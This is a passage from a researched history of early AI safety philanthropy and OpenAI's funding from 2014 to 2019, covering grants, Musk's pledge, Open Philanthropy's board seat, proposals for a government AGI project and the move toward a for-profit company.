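There is much less evidence about grant reviewers. Hassabis's professors were sceptical, but neither he nor OpenAI's founders are known to have asked a research council to fund AGI. They may not have applied because they expected a refusal. Public funders were, however, willing to consider safety research. Russell already had about $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided to fund Russell's centre without waiting to hear from the foundation, because it expected strong competition for the grant and no decision for months. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial support in the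 near future.

The way universities organise research was another obstacle. Doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, and few departments employ the engineers who keep a large cluster running. Some kinds of discovery thrive under these conditions. In January 2018 Brockman listed eight recent advances that AI researchers admired, and three came from graduate students, namely the image-recognition network AlexNet and two methods that can generate images. All three researchers he named had since left for Google or OpenAI. But a long project with a single goal is much harder to run this way, because students need publications to get jobs. OpenAI could assign a team to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2 without needing the project to provide anyone with a thesis.

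A university can avoid such problems by running a separate laboratory with its own staff. The University of California did this at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was Altman's model for OpenAI. A donor can also fund an institute without a research council's approval, as James Martin did for Bostrom's at Oxford. But universities hire slowly. When Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre in December 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most of its researchers to start in April 2017. OpenAI already had about 40 staff by the beginning of 2017.

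## How much money did philanthropy offer, and what did it pay for?

Donors funded the new university centres and, until 2019, OpenAI. They gave OpenAI much more than they gave the people who studied the dangers of AI without building it. But by the end of 2019 OpenAI had received only about 13% of the $1 billion it announced at its launch.

### Who gave what, and to whom

Very few people were paid to work on the risks of superintelligence in 2014. Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce those risks. They spent about $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Spending roughly doubled in each of the next two years, to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

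These are rough estimates. For companies, Farquhar guessed how much of their researchers' time went to safety and assumed a cost of $300,000 per person. He left out computer scientists whose work on subjects such as software verification might help with safety. But the field was tiny even if his estimates were off by a factor of three.

The table lists the period's largest gifts for which a donor, recipient or witness has given a figure. Most of the figures come from announcements and grant pages of the time, such as Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). The exceptions are the figures for Musk's and Altman's gifts to OpenAI, which come from the two men's testimony in 2026, as reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

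| Donor | Recipient | Sum | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | From January 2015 | Research on keeping AI beneficial |
| Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1.186 million | 2015 | More projects in the same round of grants |
| Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | £10 million (about $15 million) | Ten years, announced 2015 | Study of AI's opportunities and challenges |
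| Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.56 million | Five years from 2016 | AI safety research |
| Altman | OpenAI | $3.75 million | When OpenAI started | General support |
| Musk | OpenAI | About $38 million | Until 2020 | General support, including office rent |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Three years from 2017 | General support, and a partnership on safety and governance |
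| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million | Three years from October 2017 | General support |

The Leverhulme Trust funds many kinds of research, and fear of catastrophe probably mattered less to it than to the other donors. Excluding its gift, the institutes and universities in the table received about $20 million, while OpenAI received about $72 million from three donors. The table leaves out many smaller gifts, which were important to MIRI. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, several people who had got rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017, while Thiel seems to have stopped giving in this area after 2015.

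### What the 2015 grants could buy

Musk's $10 million paid for the first grant competition in AI safety. CSER (2015) announced in January that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to work in economics, law, ethics and policy. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that nearly 300 teams applied and that the Future of Life Institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The institute kept $4 million of the programme's money for later.

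That comes to about $190,000 per team for up to three years, while a founding researcher at OpenAI earned $275,000 in one year. The average also overstates what a typical team received, because it includes $1.5 million that the institute set aside for one research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

The terms were awkward for universities. The institute could spend at most $6 million of Musk's money on this round, in three equal yearly amounts, so funding any one-year or two-year projects would have left some of it unspent. Open Philanthropy added its $1.186 million partly to solve this problem. The institute also limited universities' overheads to 15% and told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions then withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected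 that the small budgets had put them off, and that this was partly why the winning projects included so little deep learning, the method that DeepMind and OpenAI were using.

Labs could also hire the people whom donors had supported elsewhere. Farquhar noted that several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. He estimated that a researcher could cost about ten times as much after such a move. Some of the growth in safety spending therefore came from higher salaries for the same people.

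### The $1 billion pledge

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2024). On 22 November 2015, Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion instead, adding, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." At its launch, OpenAI said that its backers had together committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

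Accounts of OpenAI's funding soon left out the second half of that sentence. In February 2018, Huddleston (2018) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had formed "with over $1 billion in donations". OpenAI's yearly tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show how much it had received.

| Year | Contributions | Total so far | Share of $1 billion | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $13.8 million | 1.4% | $11.2 million |
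| 2017 | $33.2 million | $47.0 million | 4.7% | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $96.9 million | 9.7% | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $130.5 million | 13.1% | $3.3 million |

The nonprofit's spending fell sharply in 2019 because OpenAI moved most of its staff into its new capped-profit company. Donations soon nearly stopped as well, and in 2022 the nonprofit received $1,611. It kept a stake in the business. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which is about a thousand times what donors had given by the end of 2019.

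Musk has lowered his figure for his donations to OpenAI over the years. In 2023 he posted that he had donated $100 million, then told CNBC that it was about $50 million. The Tribune reported at the time that TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him in official filings. But the filings were an unreliable measure, because at least $10 million of his money reached OpenAI through another charity. Under oath in April 2026, Musk put the sum at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). His expert witness had used the same figure, DW reported.

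The $38 million figure for Musk's contributions is probably about right. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation in November 2017, Musk complained that he had provided 70% of OpenAI's cash contributions. Seventy per cent of the contributions for 2016 and 2017 is about $33 million, and Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020.

Musk gave 3.8% of the announced $1 billion and about 29% of the money OpenAI had received by the end of 2019. He had promised to cover whatever the others did not provide, and they provided about $92 million. Taken literally, that promise obliged him to give about $908 million, of which he paid 4%. *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) reports that he conceded in court that he had spoken of committing up to that amount, but said that he had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders and had also contributed his reputation and ideas. Bloomberg's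 *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that no contract set the terms of his gift, and there is no sign that OpenAI had a contract obliging him to give more.

Donations to OpenAI fell short of the figure Musk had chosen to impress people, but they nearly matched the original plan. By the end of 2018, donors had given 97% of the $100 million that Altman and Brockman first hoped for. This covered everything OpenAI had spent up to then, with about $5 million left over, and paid for roughly the lab the founders had set out to build.

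The announcement may have made fundraising harder, because donors who believed the press reports had little reason to give to an organisation that already had a billion dollars. This is a guess, but Musk did complain to Brockman about "all these names on the website" who had not contributed.

### What OpenAI did with the money

Salaries took up 59% of OpenAI's spending in 2016. Sutskever alone received $1.9 million that year, more than the $1.75 million that Farquhar gives as MIRI's whole budget. By 2018 salaries were down to 26% of spending, and compute probably accounted for much of the rest.

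OpenAI also got discounted compute, which its donation figures may not fully reflect. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it compute with a list price of $60 million for $10 million, according to a term sheet in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. At list price, the discount was worth more than all the cash donors gave in 2016 and 2017. In return Microsoft wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" its products. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand. Four days later Musk's chief of staff described a revised offer of $50 million with no strings attached, and Musk accepted it provided Microsoft did not use the deal in its marketing.

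Very little of OpenAI's early money went to safety. Farquhar estimated that it had roughly one full-time-equivalent safety researcher at the end of 2016. At his assumed cost of $300,000 a year, that would be less than 3% of OpenAI's 2016 spending. The estimate rests on hearsay about hiring, and OpenAI later expanded its safety work. But in its first full year OpenAI spent 1.7 times as much as the whole field Farquhar measured, mostly on making AI more capable. OpenAI's donors could reply, as its founders did, that only a leading lab would have much influence over AGI.

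### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a board seat

Open Philanthropy accepted a version of that argument. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the money mattered less than the access, and that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership.

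Open Philanthropy reasoned that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived soon, within about 20 years. In that case, the labs at the frontier would probably have far more influence than organisations that only studied the risk. It saw two labs, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were trying to build such AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought a funder close to one of them could argue for more safety research, learn how the field worked and make the subject respectable among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy also expected this closeness to help it react to events, which mattered because it did not trust anyone's predictions more than ten years ahead.

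Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought keeping some breakthroughs secure might be safer. It considered the disagreement a reason to get involved, since the two organisations could learn from each other.

OpenAI first asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. A grant restricted to safety would have been much smaller, because OpenAI had so few safety researchers to pay, and it might not have come with a board seat. But general support meant that a foundation worried about AI was paying for work it did not describe as safety work. About three quarters of the roughly $40 million in Open Philanthropy grants listed in the table above went to OpenAI.

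The write-up also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the people best placed to advise Open Philanthropy about OpenAI therefore worked at OpenAI, though these ties do not show that the grant was a mistake.

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman, an early critic, wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money was not meaningful to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about safety. The endorsement was surely valuable, but the money was meaningful too, because OpenAI did not have a billion dollars. Ten million dollars was 30% of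 all the contributions it received in 2017.

That figure strengthens a different objection, that the grant sped up a lab that was itself speeding up the race to AGI. People in the same circles have made this objection more often as OpenAI has grown. The best reply is that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that with less money from donors it would have turned to investors sooner. The grant may have both helped OpenAI grow in 2017 and 2018 and kept it a pure nonprofit for a little longer.

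The effect of the board seat is harder to judge. OpenAI's tax returns list Karnofsky as a director from 2017 to 2021. He was one of eight directors in March 2019, when OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, although he had reportedly disliked the idea of a for-profit in 2017. He may have improved the company's terms. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but little has become public since then that would let an outsider tell.

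### How much more could OpenAI have raised?

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. The talks broke down on 20 September, and Musk wrote that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". This put a condition on an open-ended promise he had made less than two years earlier. He was understandably angry, because he feared he was giving free money to people who would leave to found a start-up.

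Two days later Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, wrote to him with what Altman had told her about fundraising. Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions but was unsure about more. He also said that the move towards a for-profit had irked Karnofsky, who had "potentially offered" a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though he had not firmly committed. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million.

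This is a third-hand account of Karnofsky's position, and the $100 million was Altman's number. Still, that sum would have been more than three times Open Philanthropy's existing grant and about twice what OpenAI spent in 2018. The released emails do not show anyone following up, and Open Philanthropy is not known to have made a formal offer.

In November Musk told Brockman that the effort was hopeless. According to Brockman's notes, which OpenAI published in January 2026 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, Musk said that he had worked hard on Bill Gates, who "didn't even stop by" the office, and that Moskovitz had donated but never visited. He said donors were "going to run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI would eventually need $10 billion. Musk still encouraged the OpenAI team to try, and boasted that he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week.

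When Musk's money stopped, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered OpenAI's salaries and running costs. In February 2018 OpenAI announced that Hoffman was "significantly increasing" his contribution and named new donors, among them Tallinn, McCaleb and Gabe Newell, who runs the video-game company Valve. Altman later testified that OpenAI had been running "on a shoestring". *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026) reports that OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. It lists Amazon's cloud business and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research among the major donors.

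Altman's forecast of tens of millions was the accurate one, but philanthropy might have been able to provide more. OpenAI was asking for money just after its largest donor had stopped giving and while its leaders were unsure whether it should remain a nonprofit. Donors are less likely to give $100 million to a charity whose leaders would prefer to run a company. In early November, before most of the fundraising, Brockman and Sutskever had concluded that they "truly want" a for-profit benefit corporation, with a well-funded nonprofit as their second choice.

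Brockman estimated in his notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". A few large gifts could have covered that. But OpenAI expected to eventually need $10 billion, 77 times what donors had given by the end of 2019. By January 2018 Brockman was telling Musk that people who believed in AGI had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments".

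Philanthropy could very probably have kept OpenAI running as a nonprofit for several more years, and nobody fully tested how much it could provide. It would probably not have paid for a competitor to Google. The limit was what rich people were willing to give as well as what they had. Brockman noted in November that "of course" Musk would not put his personal money on the line or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wondered, "then why not?"

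### Did any donor consider a public institution?

No donor is known to have considered paying for a public institution, though some may have done so privately, since foundations usually explain only the grants they make. Berkeley is a state university, but Open Philanthropy's grant supported a professor's research centre there and gave the state no new role in AI. The Oxford and Cambridge centre that Musk's programme helped to fund was meant to study policy, so it could at most advise a government.

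Open Philanthropy's write-ups suggest why the idea did not come up. When it wanted influence over the development of AGI, it looked for organisations in "industry", which it defined as outside academia and government, because they were already trying to build AGI. No public AGI laboratory existed for it to support. It also listed "counterproductive regulation" as a risk of drawing attention to the field when it explained its 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, although it expected the grant to make such regulation less likely.

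Donors could in principle have given money to the state. The Smithsonian Institution exists because an English scientist, James Smithson, left his fortune to the United States in the 1820s. But Congress did not agree on how to use the money until 1846. American agencies still generally need permission from Congress to accept private gifts, whereas OpenAI could accept one as soon as its board agreed.

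The philanthropic money was too little to build AGI in a public or private laboratory, but it could have paid for a capable regulator or monitoring office. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per person a year, Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have employed 33 specialists for three years, enough to staff a small version of the agency in the proposal Altman showed Karnofsky in 2015.

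## Was a government project ever seriously pursued?

The founders' main released correspondence mentions a government project only once. On 21 July 2017 Greg Brockman wrote to Musk, with a copy to Sutskever, that OpenAI's path "must be":

1. a nonprofit for AI research, until the end of 2017
2. a for-profit company for AI research and hardware, from 2018
3. "Government project (when: ??)"

### What became of the third stage

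Musk had prompted the email about ten hours earlier by forwarding a New York Times article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and he thought this might be "another reason to change course".

The founders were already reconsidering the nonprofit. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought it might no longer be the right form. A week later Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the lab's next tasks, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. So the news from China doesn't explain the second stage, but it probably explains the third. Musk was worried about theft, and a lab with 55 staff was unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A government could vet the staff, guard the building and classify the results.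 This explanation is an inference, because Brockman gave no reason in the public part of the email, and a redacted passage follows his list.

Brockman also didn't explain what he meant by a government project. It could have meant taking over OpenAI, making it part of a larger state programme or hiring it as a contractor, and a contractor could remain a private lab. Investors would also own part of the company before the government became involved, so officials would have to buy them out or bargain with them.

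Musk replied that he had a "tentative game plan" and wanted to talk that weekend. Their conversation is not on record. When OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024, its summary covered the move to a for-profit but left out the government stage described in the email.

The idea then disappears from the released documents. In late August Zilis sent Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever still had about the new company. The questions covered control, Musk's time, shares and fundraising, but not a government role. In September Musk sketched a board of 12 people, or perhaps 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He wanted members who understood technology and had "strong & sensible morals", and he set aside seats for shareholders, investors and independent directors but none for a public body. A week later Brockman and Sutskever told him they feared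 his terms could make him an AGI dictator. They asked only for "some other structure" and did not suggest public control, though it would have been one obvious answer to that fear.

After the talks failed, the founders considered a for-profit benefit corporation, a merger with Tesla, more donations and a sale of cryptocurrency. Andrej Karpathy also considered Apple and Amazon as possible parent companies, but told Musk that he saw no source except Tesla that might provide money on Google's scale within a decade. In his long strategy email of 31 January 2018, Brockman mentioned governments only as an audience for OpenAI's "trusted, unbiased policy advice".

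In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The wording would cover a government laboratory as well as a company. But OpenAI would work out the terms case by case, and the promise applied only if someone else started such a project.

### The reported request for billions

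Two further claims about OpenAI and governments come from The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman. This report takes them from other outlets' summaries of the investigation.

Altman asked the US government to fund OpenAI. *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* (Landymore) reports that from 2017 he repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He reportedly said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim decided that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme.

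The agencies' failure to find anything is strong evidence against the claim, since looking for such programmes is their job, but it doesn't show that Altman knew the claim was false. China had published an ambitious plan for AI that July, and someone in Silicon Valley could have heard an exaggerated version of it and believed it. But a public plan to lead in AI is very different from a secret crash programme to build AGI, and someone who cited such a programme when asking for billions should have had a better source.

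Even if the account is entirely accurate, Altman was asking the state to pay for a private lab. The summaries do not mention any offer to let officials run OpenAI or own what it built. The closest precedent is probably Musk's own SpaceX, which won a $1.6 billion NASA contract in 2008 to carry cargo to the space station and remained privately owned. But NASA was buying a service it could describe and inspect. OpenAI had a program that played a video game, and the lab could not say when AGI would arrive or how it would make AGI safe.

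The officials Altman was talking to also could not have approved the project on their own, because a new programme costing billions would have needed money from Congress. OpenAI is known to have appeared there only once before 2018, at a 2016 hearing where Brockman asked for more basic research. If Altman did make the pitch, it is the only known case from these years of an AGI lab asking a government for money on that scale. But it is poor evidence of how officials would have treated a serious proposal for a public laboratory, because they seem to have rejected his claim about China, and there is no sign that anyone showed them a design for a laboratory.

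### The "countries plan"

OpenAI disputes the second claim. Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, had presented ways to avoid an international arms race over AI, including a body through which countries would cooperate on safety. Brockman reportedly suggested nearly the opposite. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* says the idea was for OpenAI to make money from the rivalry between states such as China and Russia, possibly by getting them to outbid each other. Staff came to call it the "countries plan".

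Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the plan for governments to fund OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Every government might prefer that nobody paid OpenAI. But if one might pay, the others would worry about being left without AGI and feel pressure to contribute. In Clark's words, the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about resigning.

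OpenAI called this description "ridiculous". It told The New Yorker that, at most, people had "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. As PC Gamer reports it, that denial covers the plan involving countries but not the request for billions.

Some version of the discussion very probably took place. Hedley and Clark both described it on the record, though Clark now works for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. A junior researcher remembered the meeting, and The New Yorker said it had seen documents from the time. The story was also circulating two years before the investigation. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that in June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner told a podcast he had heard "from multiple people" of a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI years after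 2017, so he was repeating what colleagues had told him. It is much harder to judge how close the executives came to acting on the plan. OpenAI admits only to loose talk about cooperation, while The New Yorker reported that the plan was popular with its executives.

As the former employees describe it, the plan would have made governments OpenAI's customers. CERN's member states pay to share a machine and its results, but under the countries plan each state would have paid for fear of what another might do with a technology that OpenAI still owned. Brockman's third stage and the countries plan date from the same year and apparently came from the same person, so it is risky to read too much public spirit into the words "government project" in his July email.

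### What other people proposed

Outside the labs, a few people did describe a public project, though nobody got as far as a budget and a treaty.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom cited CERN, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project as examples of international collaboration. He expected collaboration on AI to be harder because a country that thought it could succeed alone would be tempted to try. A country inside a joint project might also use its discoveries in a secret national project, and fear of this could keep others from joining. He thought cooperation would become more likely if governments recognised the danger early and could monitor every serious project, but neither condition held at the time.

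The psychologist Gary Marcus made the best-known proposal in a New York Times essay on 29 July 2017, eight days after Brockman's email. He thought AI research was stuck because university groups were too small for the hard problems, while companies had the resources but spent them on narrower things such as placing advertisements. He wanted an international mission modelled on CERN, perhaps to teach machines to read and understand the medical literature, with the results belonging to the public. He described OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, as tiny by comparison.

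European researchers made two similar appeals in 2018. In April a group of machine-learning scientists published an open letter calling for ELLIS, an intergovernmental institute with sites in several countries. In June another group launched CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories with a planned central hub comparable to CERN. Both groups mainly wanted to stop talented people from leaving for American companies.

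| | Who would pay | Who would govern | Who would do the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, for comparison | Member states, roughly in proportion to national income | A council in which each member state has one vote | Its own staff and thousands of visiting university scientists |
| Bostrom's joint project, 2014 | The participating governments | The same governments, with no detailed design | A team that might have to work in near-total isolation |
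| Marcus's AI mission, 2017 | Unspecified, on a scale like CERN's | Unspecified | Scientists from many countries |
| ELLIS and CLAIRE, 2018 | European governments and the EU | Intergovernmental or shared among laboratories | Leading European AI researchers |

Only Bostrom was writing about how to survive superintelligence. Marcus wanted AI to advance faster, and the Europeans wanted more of the progress to happen in Europe. Anyone who feared AGI had reason to hesitate over all three later plans, since a well-funded public laboratory with no special interest in safety would be one more competitor. It would also share its results with everyone, and Sutskever had already privately given up on that part of OpenAI's original theory.

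No government backed any of the plans, either. CERN began with a 1949 proposal by the French physicist Louis de Broglie and was founded in 1954, after diplomats and scientists had spent years persuading a dozen countries to sign. Particle physics also had no products to sell, so its sponsors gave up little by sharing it. AI already had commercial and military uses, and the countries with the strongest researchers had the least to gain from pooling talent. ELLIS and CLAIRE became useful networks of existing laboratories, but in those years European governments did not fund the large central institution that each group had wanted.

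Altman and Musk could have given such a plan the publicity it lacked. Musk spoke to a meeting of state governors that same July and asked for a regulator. The released emails show no sign that he or the other founders discussed Marcus's essay.

### Could the US government have afforded it?

The White House estimated unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and expected about $1.2 billion for 2016. OpenAI's founders were discussing sums that were large for a charity, but a government already spending this much every year could have afforded most of them.

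| | Sum | Compared with federal AI research in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending in 2017 | $28.7 million | 2.6% |
| DeepMind's operating costs in 2016, without compute, according to Karpathy | About $250 million | 23% |
| OpenAI's first fundraising round, as discussed in August 2017 | $200 million to $1 billion | 18% to 91% |
| Hardware needed to build AGI, according to Sutskever in July 2017 | Less than $10 billion | Up to nine years' worth |

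The comparison slightly overstates what the government could have put into AGI. Its $1.1 billion was spread over several agencies and many projects, most of them unrelated to AGI, and no official could have moved the whole sum to one laboratory, so a public project would have needed new money. Spending Sutskever's $10 billion over ten years would have roughly doubled the federal AI research budget, at a yearly cost close to CERN's. Sutskever's figure was also a guess. By December 2018 Musk was telling OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and a project on that scale would have cost several times what the government openly spent on AI.

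Still, American agencies were buying equipment on the scale OpenAI wanted. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs and wanted 5,000. Sutskever expected these to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. In June 2018 the Department of Energy unveiled Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with more than 27,000 GPUs. That September DARPA announced a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programmes.

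The government lacked an official who both wanted AGI and had a budget. The Department of Energy had bought Summit for science and energy research, and DARPA divided its money among projects with their own goals. The White House had concluded in 2016 that general AI was decades away. Its science office, which had organised that work, then had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019, so a technologist with a good proposal in 2017 would have struggled to find the right person to send it to.

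### What Altman said later

Altman has since said more than once that governments ought to have built AGI. In an interview before a talk on 1 May 2024, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard*, he said it was "exciting" that private industry was developing AI, but that at another time, or in a world arranged differently, "it would happen in government". That November, he told Debora Spar of Harvard Business School, "In a well-functioning society this would be a government project" (quoted in Confino (2024), *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’*). He added that since that wasn't happening, it was better for AI to be an American project in its present form.

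By then the idea had become respectable in Washington. In the same week, a commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) counts this among growing calls for government involvement.

Some of Altman's other remarks sound similar but concern smaller proposals. Phartiyal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (2023) quotes him telling an audience in New Delhi that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", but he was talking about using AI in public services such as health care. In November 2025 he suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. He was explaining OpenAI's position a day after its finance chief raised the possibility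 of government loan guarantees. He was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon when he pledged deference to the government in March 2026, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

There is little sign that he preferred a government project at the time. In March 2015 he asked governments to regulate superhuman AI, not to build it, and by May he was proposing that Y Combinator build it. He was not on Brockman's email about the three stages. The reported pitch to intelligence officials would show that he wanted public money, which is different from wanting a government project.

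An interview from January 2019, weeks before OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, gives some idea of how Sam Altman thought about institutions. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), he called the joint-stock corporation the most important invention of the Industrial Revolution and said he liked the idea of a cryptocurrency that could redistribute wealth "outside the control of any government". The economist Tyler Cowen asked what he would do if Hyman Rickover, the admiral who created the US nuclear navy, came to Y Combinator. Altman called the nuclear navy one of history's great feats of engineering and said that "we would definitely fund him". The answer is weak evidence because the question was playful and put to an investor, but Rickover's navy was a clear example of a government project, and Altman imagined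 him running a start-up.

Altman's explanations for the for-profit company also give reason to doubt that he had preferred a government project. In October 2022 he told Musk that OpenAI had seen "no alternative" to changing its structure because it needed so much capital. In May 2026 he testified that a for-profit was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If he had wanted a government project, he would presumably have counted it as an alternative, unless he had already tried to get government support and failed. He may have done so if the account of his 2017 pitch is right, but then he would have been asking for billions to expand his own lab.

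He may well mean what he says now. AGI looked much closer in 2024 than it had in 2015, and its builders had far more power, so an honest person could have changed his mind about who should have it. But at the Harvard event in May 2024 he also said that if he could go back to 2015, he would start OpenAI as a for-profit company.

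## Why did OpenAI turn from donors to investors?

In 2017 Altman and his co-founders were running OpenAI as a charity, and they took about 20 months to settle on a new structure. They considered merging with a chip maker, forming a company that Musk would control, staying a nonprofit, selling digital tokens and joining Tesla. In March 2019 they announced a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In 2024 Altman may have wished that he had started OpenAI as a company.

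### What the founders thought AGI would cost

OpenAI's need for money became urgent because of its work on the video game Dota 2. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that every experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, though the program was only playing the simple one-against-one version. Winning the full five-against-five game would take experiments at least ten times as large. Musk replied that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

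The estimates then grew for a year and a half. Most of the estimates below come from the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but the November 2017 figures come from Brockman's notes and a later account by OpenAI.

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Up to $12 million to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year |
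| July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion of hardware to build AGI |
| August 2017 | Zilis, after talking to Brockman and Sutskever | A first fundraising round of $200 million to $1 billion, since one data centre would cost about $100 million |
| November 2017 | Brockman | At most $150 million for 2018, and $10 billion eventually |
| January 2018 | Karpathy | About $250 million for DeepMind's operating costs in 2016, without compute, and perhaps $500 million a year by 2018 |
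| December 2018 | Musk | "Billions per year immediately or forget it" |

Donations could cover the next cluster, but the hardware for AGI might cost 800 times as much. Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially, and he wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

These were guesses, and some of the people making them had a stake in the answer. Sutskever was asking for more hardware, and Karpathy, who worked for Tesla, was arguing that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla. But if anything, Sutskever guessed too low. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI still had not built AGI by then.

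Karpathy and Musk were also estimating what it would take to compete with Google. DeepMind's costs were small relative to the profits of its parent company, Alphabet, which made about $20 billion in 2016. OpenAI needed billions because its founders had decided that it must be one of the leading builders of AI. A lab that only studied how to make AI safe would not have needed to match DeepMind's spending.

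### Cerebras and the fight over control

The first option was to merge with Cerebras, a start-up designing an AI chip. Sutskever thought its design was far ahead of the competition, and that exclusive access to it would put OpenAI far ahead too. In July 2017 Brockman and Musk discussed a "reverse merger", which usually means merging into another company to take over its corporate form. That would presumably have given OpenAI chips and also shares it could sell. A week later Sutskever listed negotiating the merger terms among OpenAI's next tasks.

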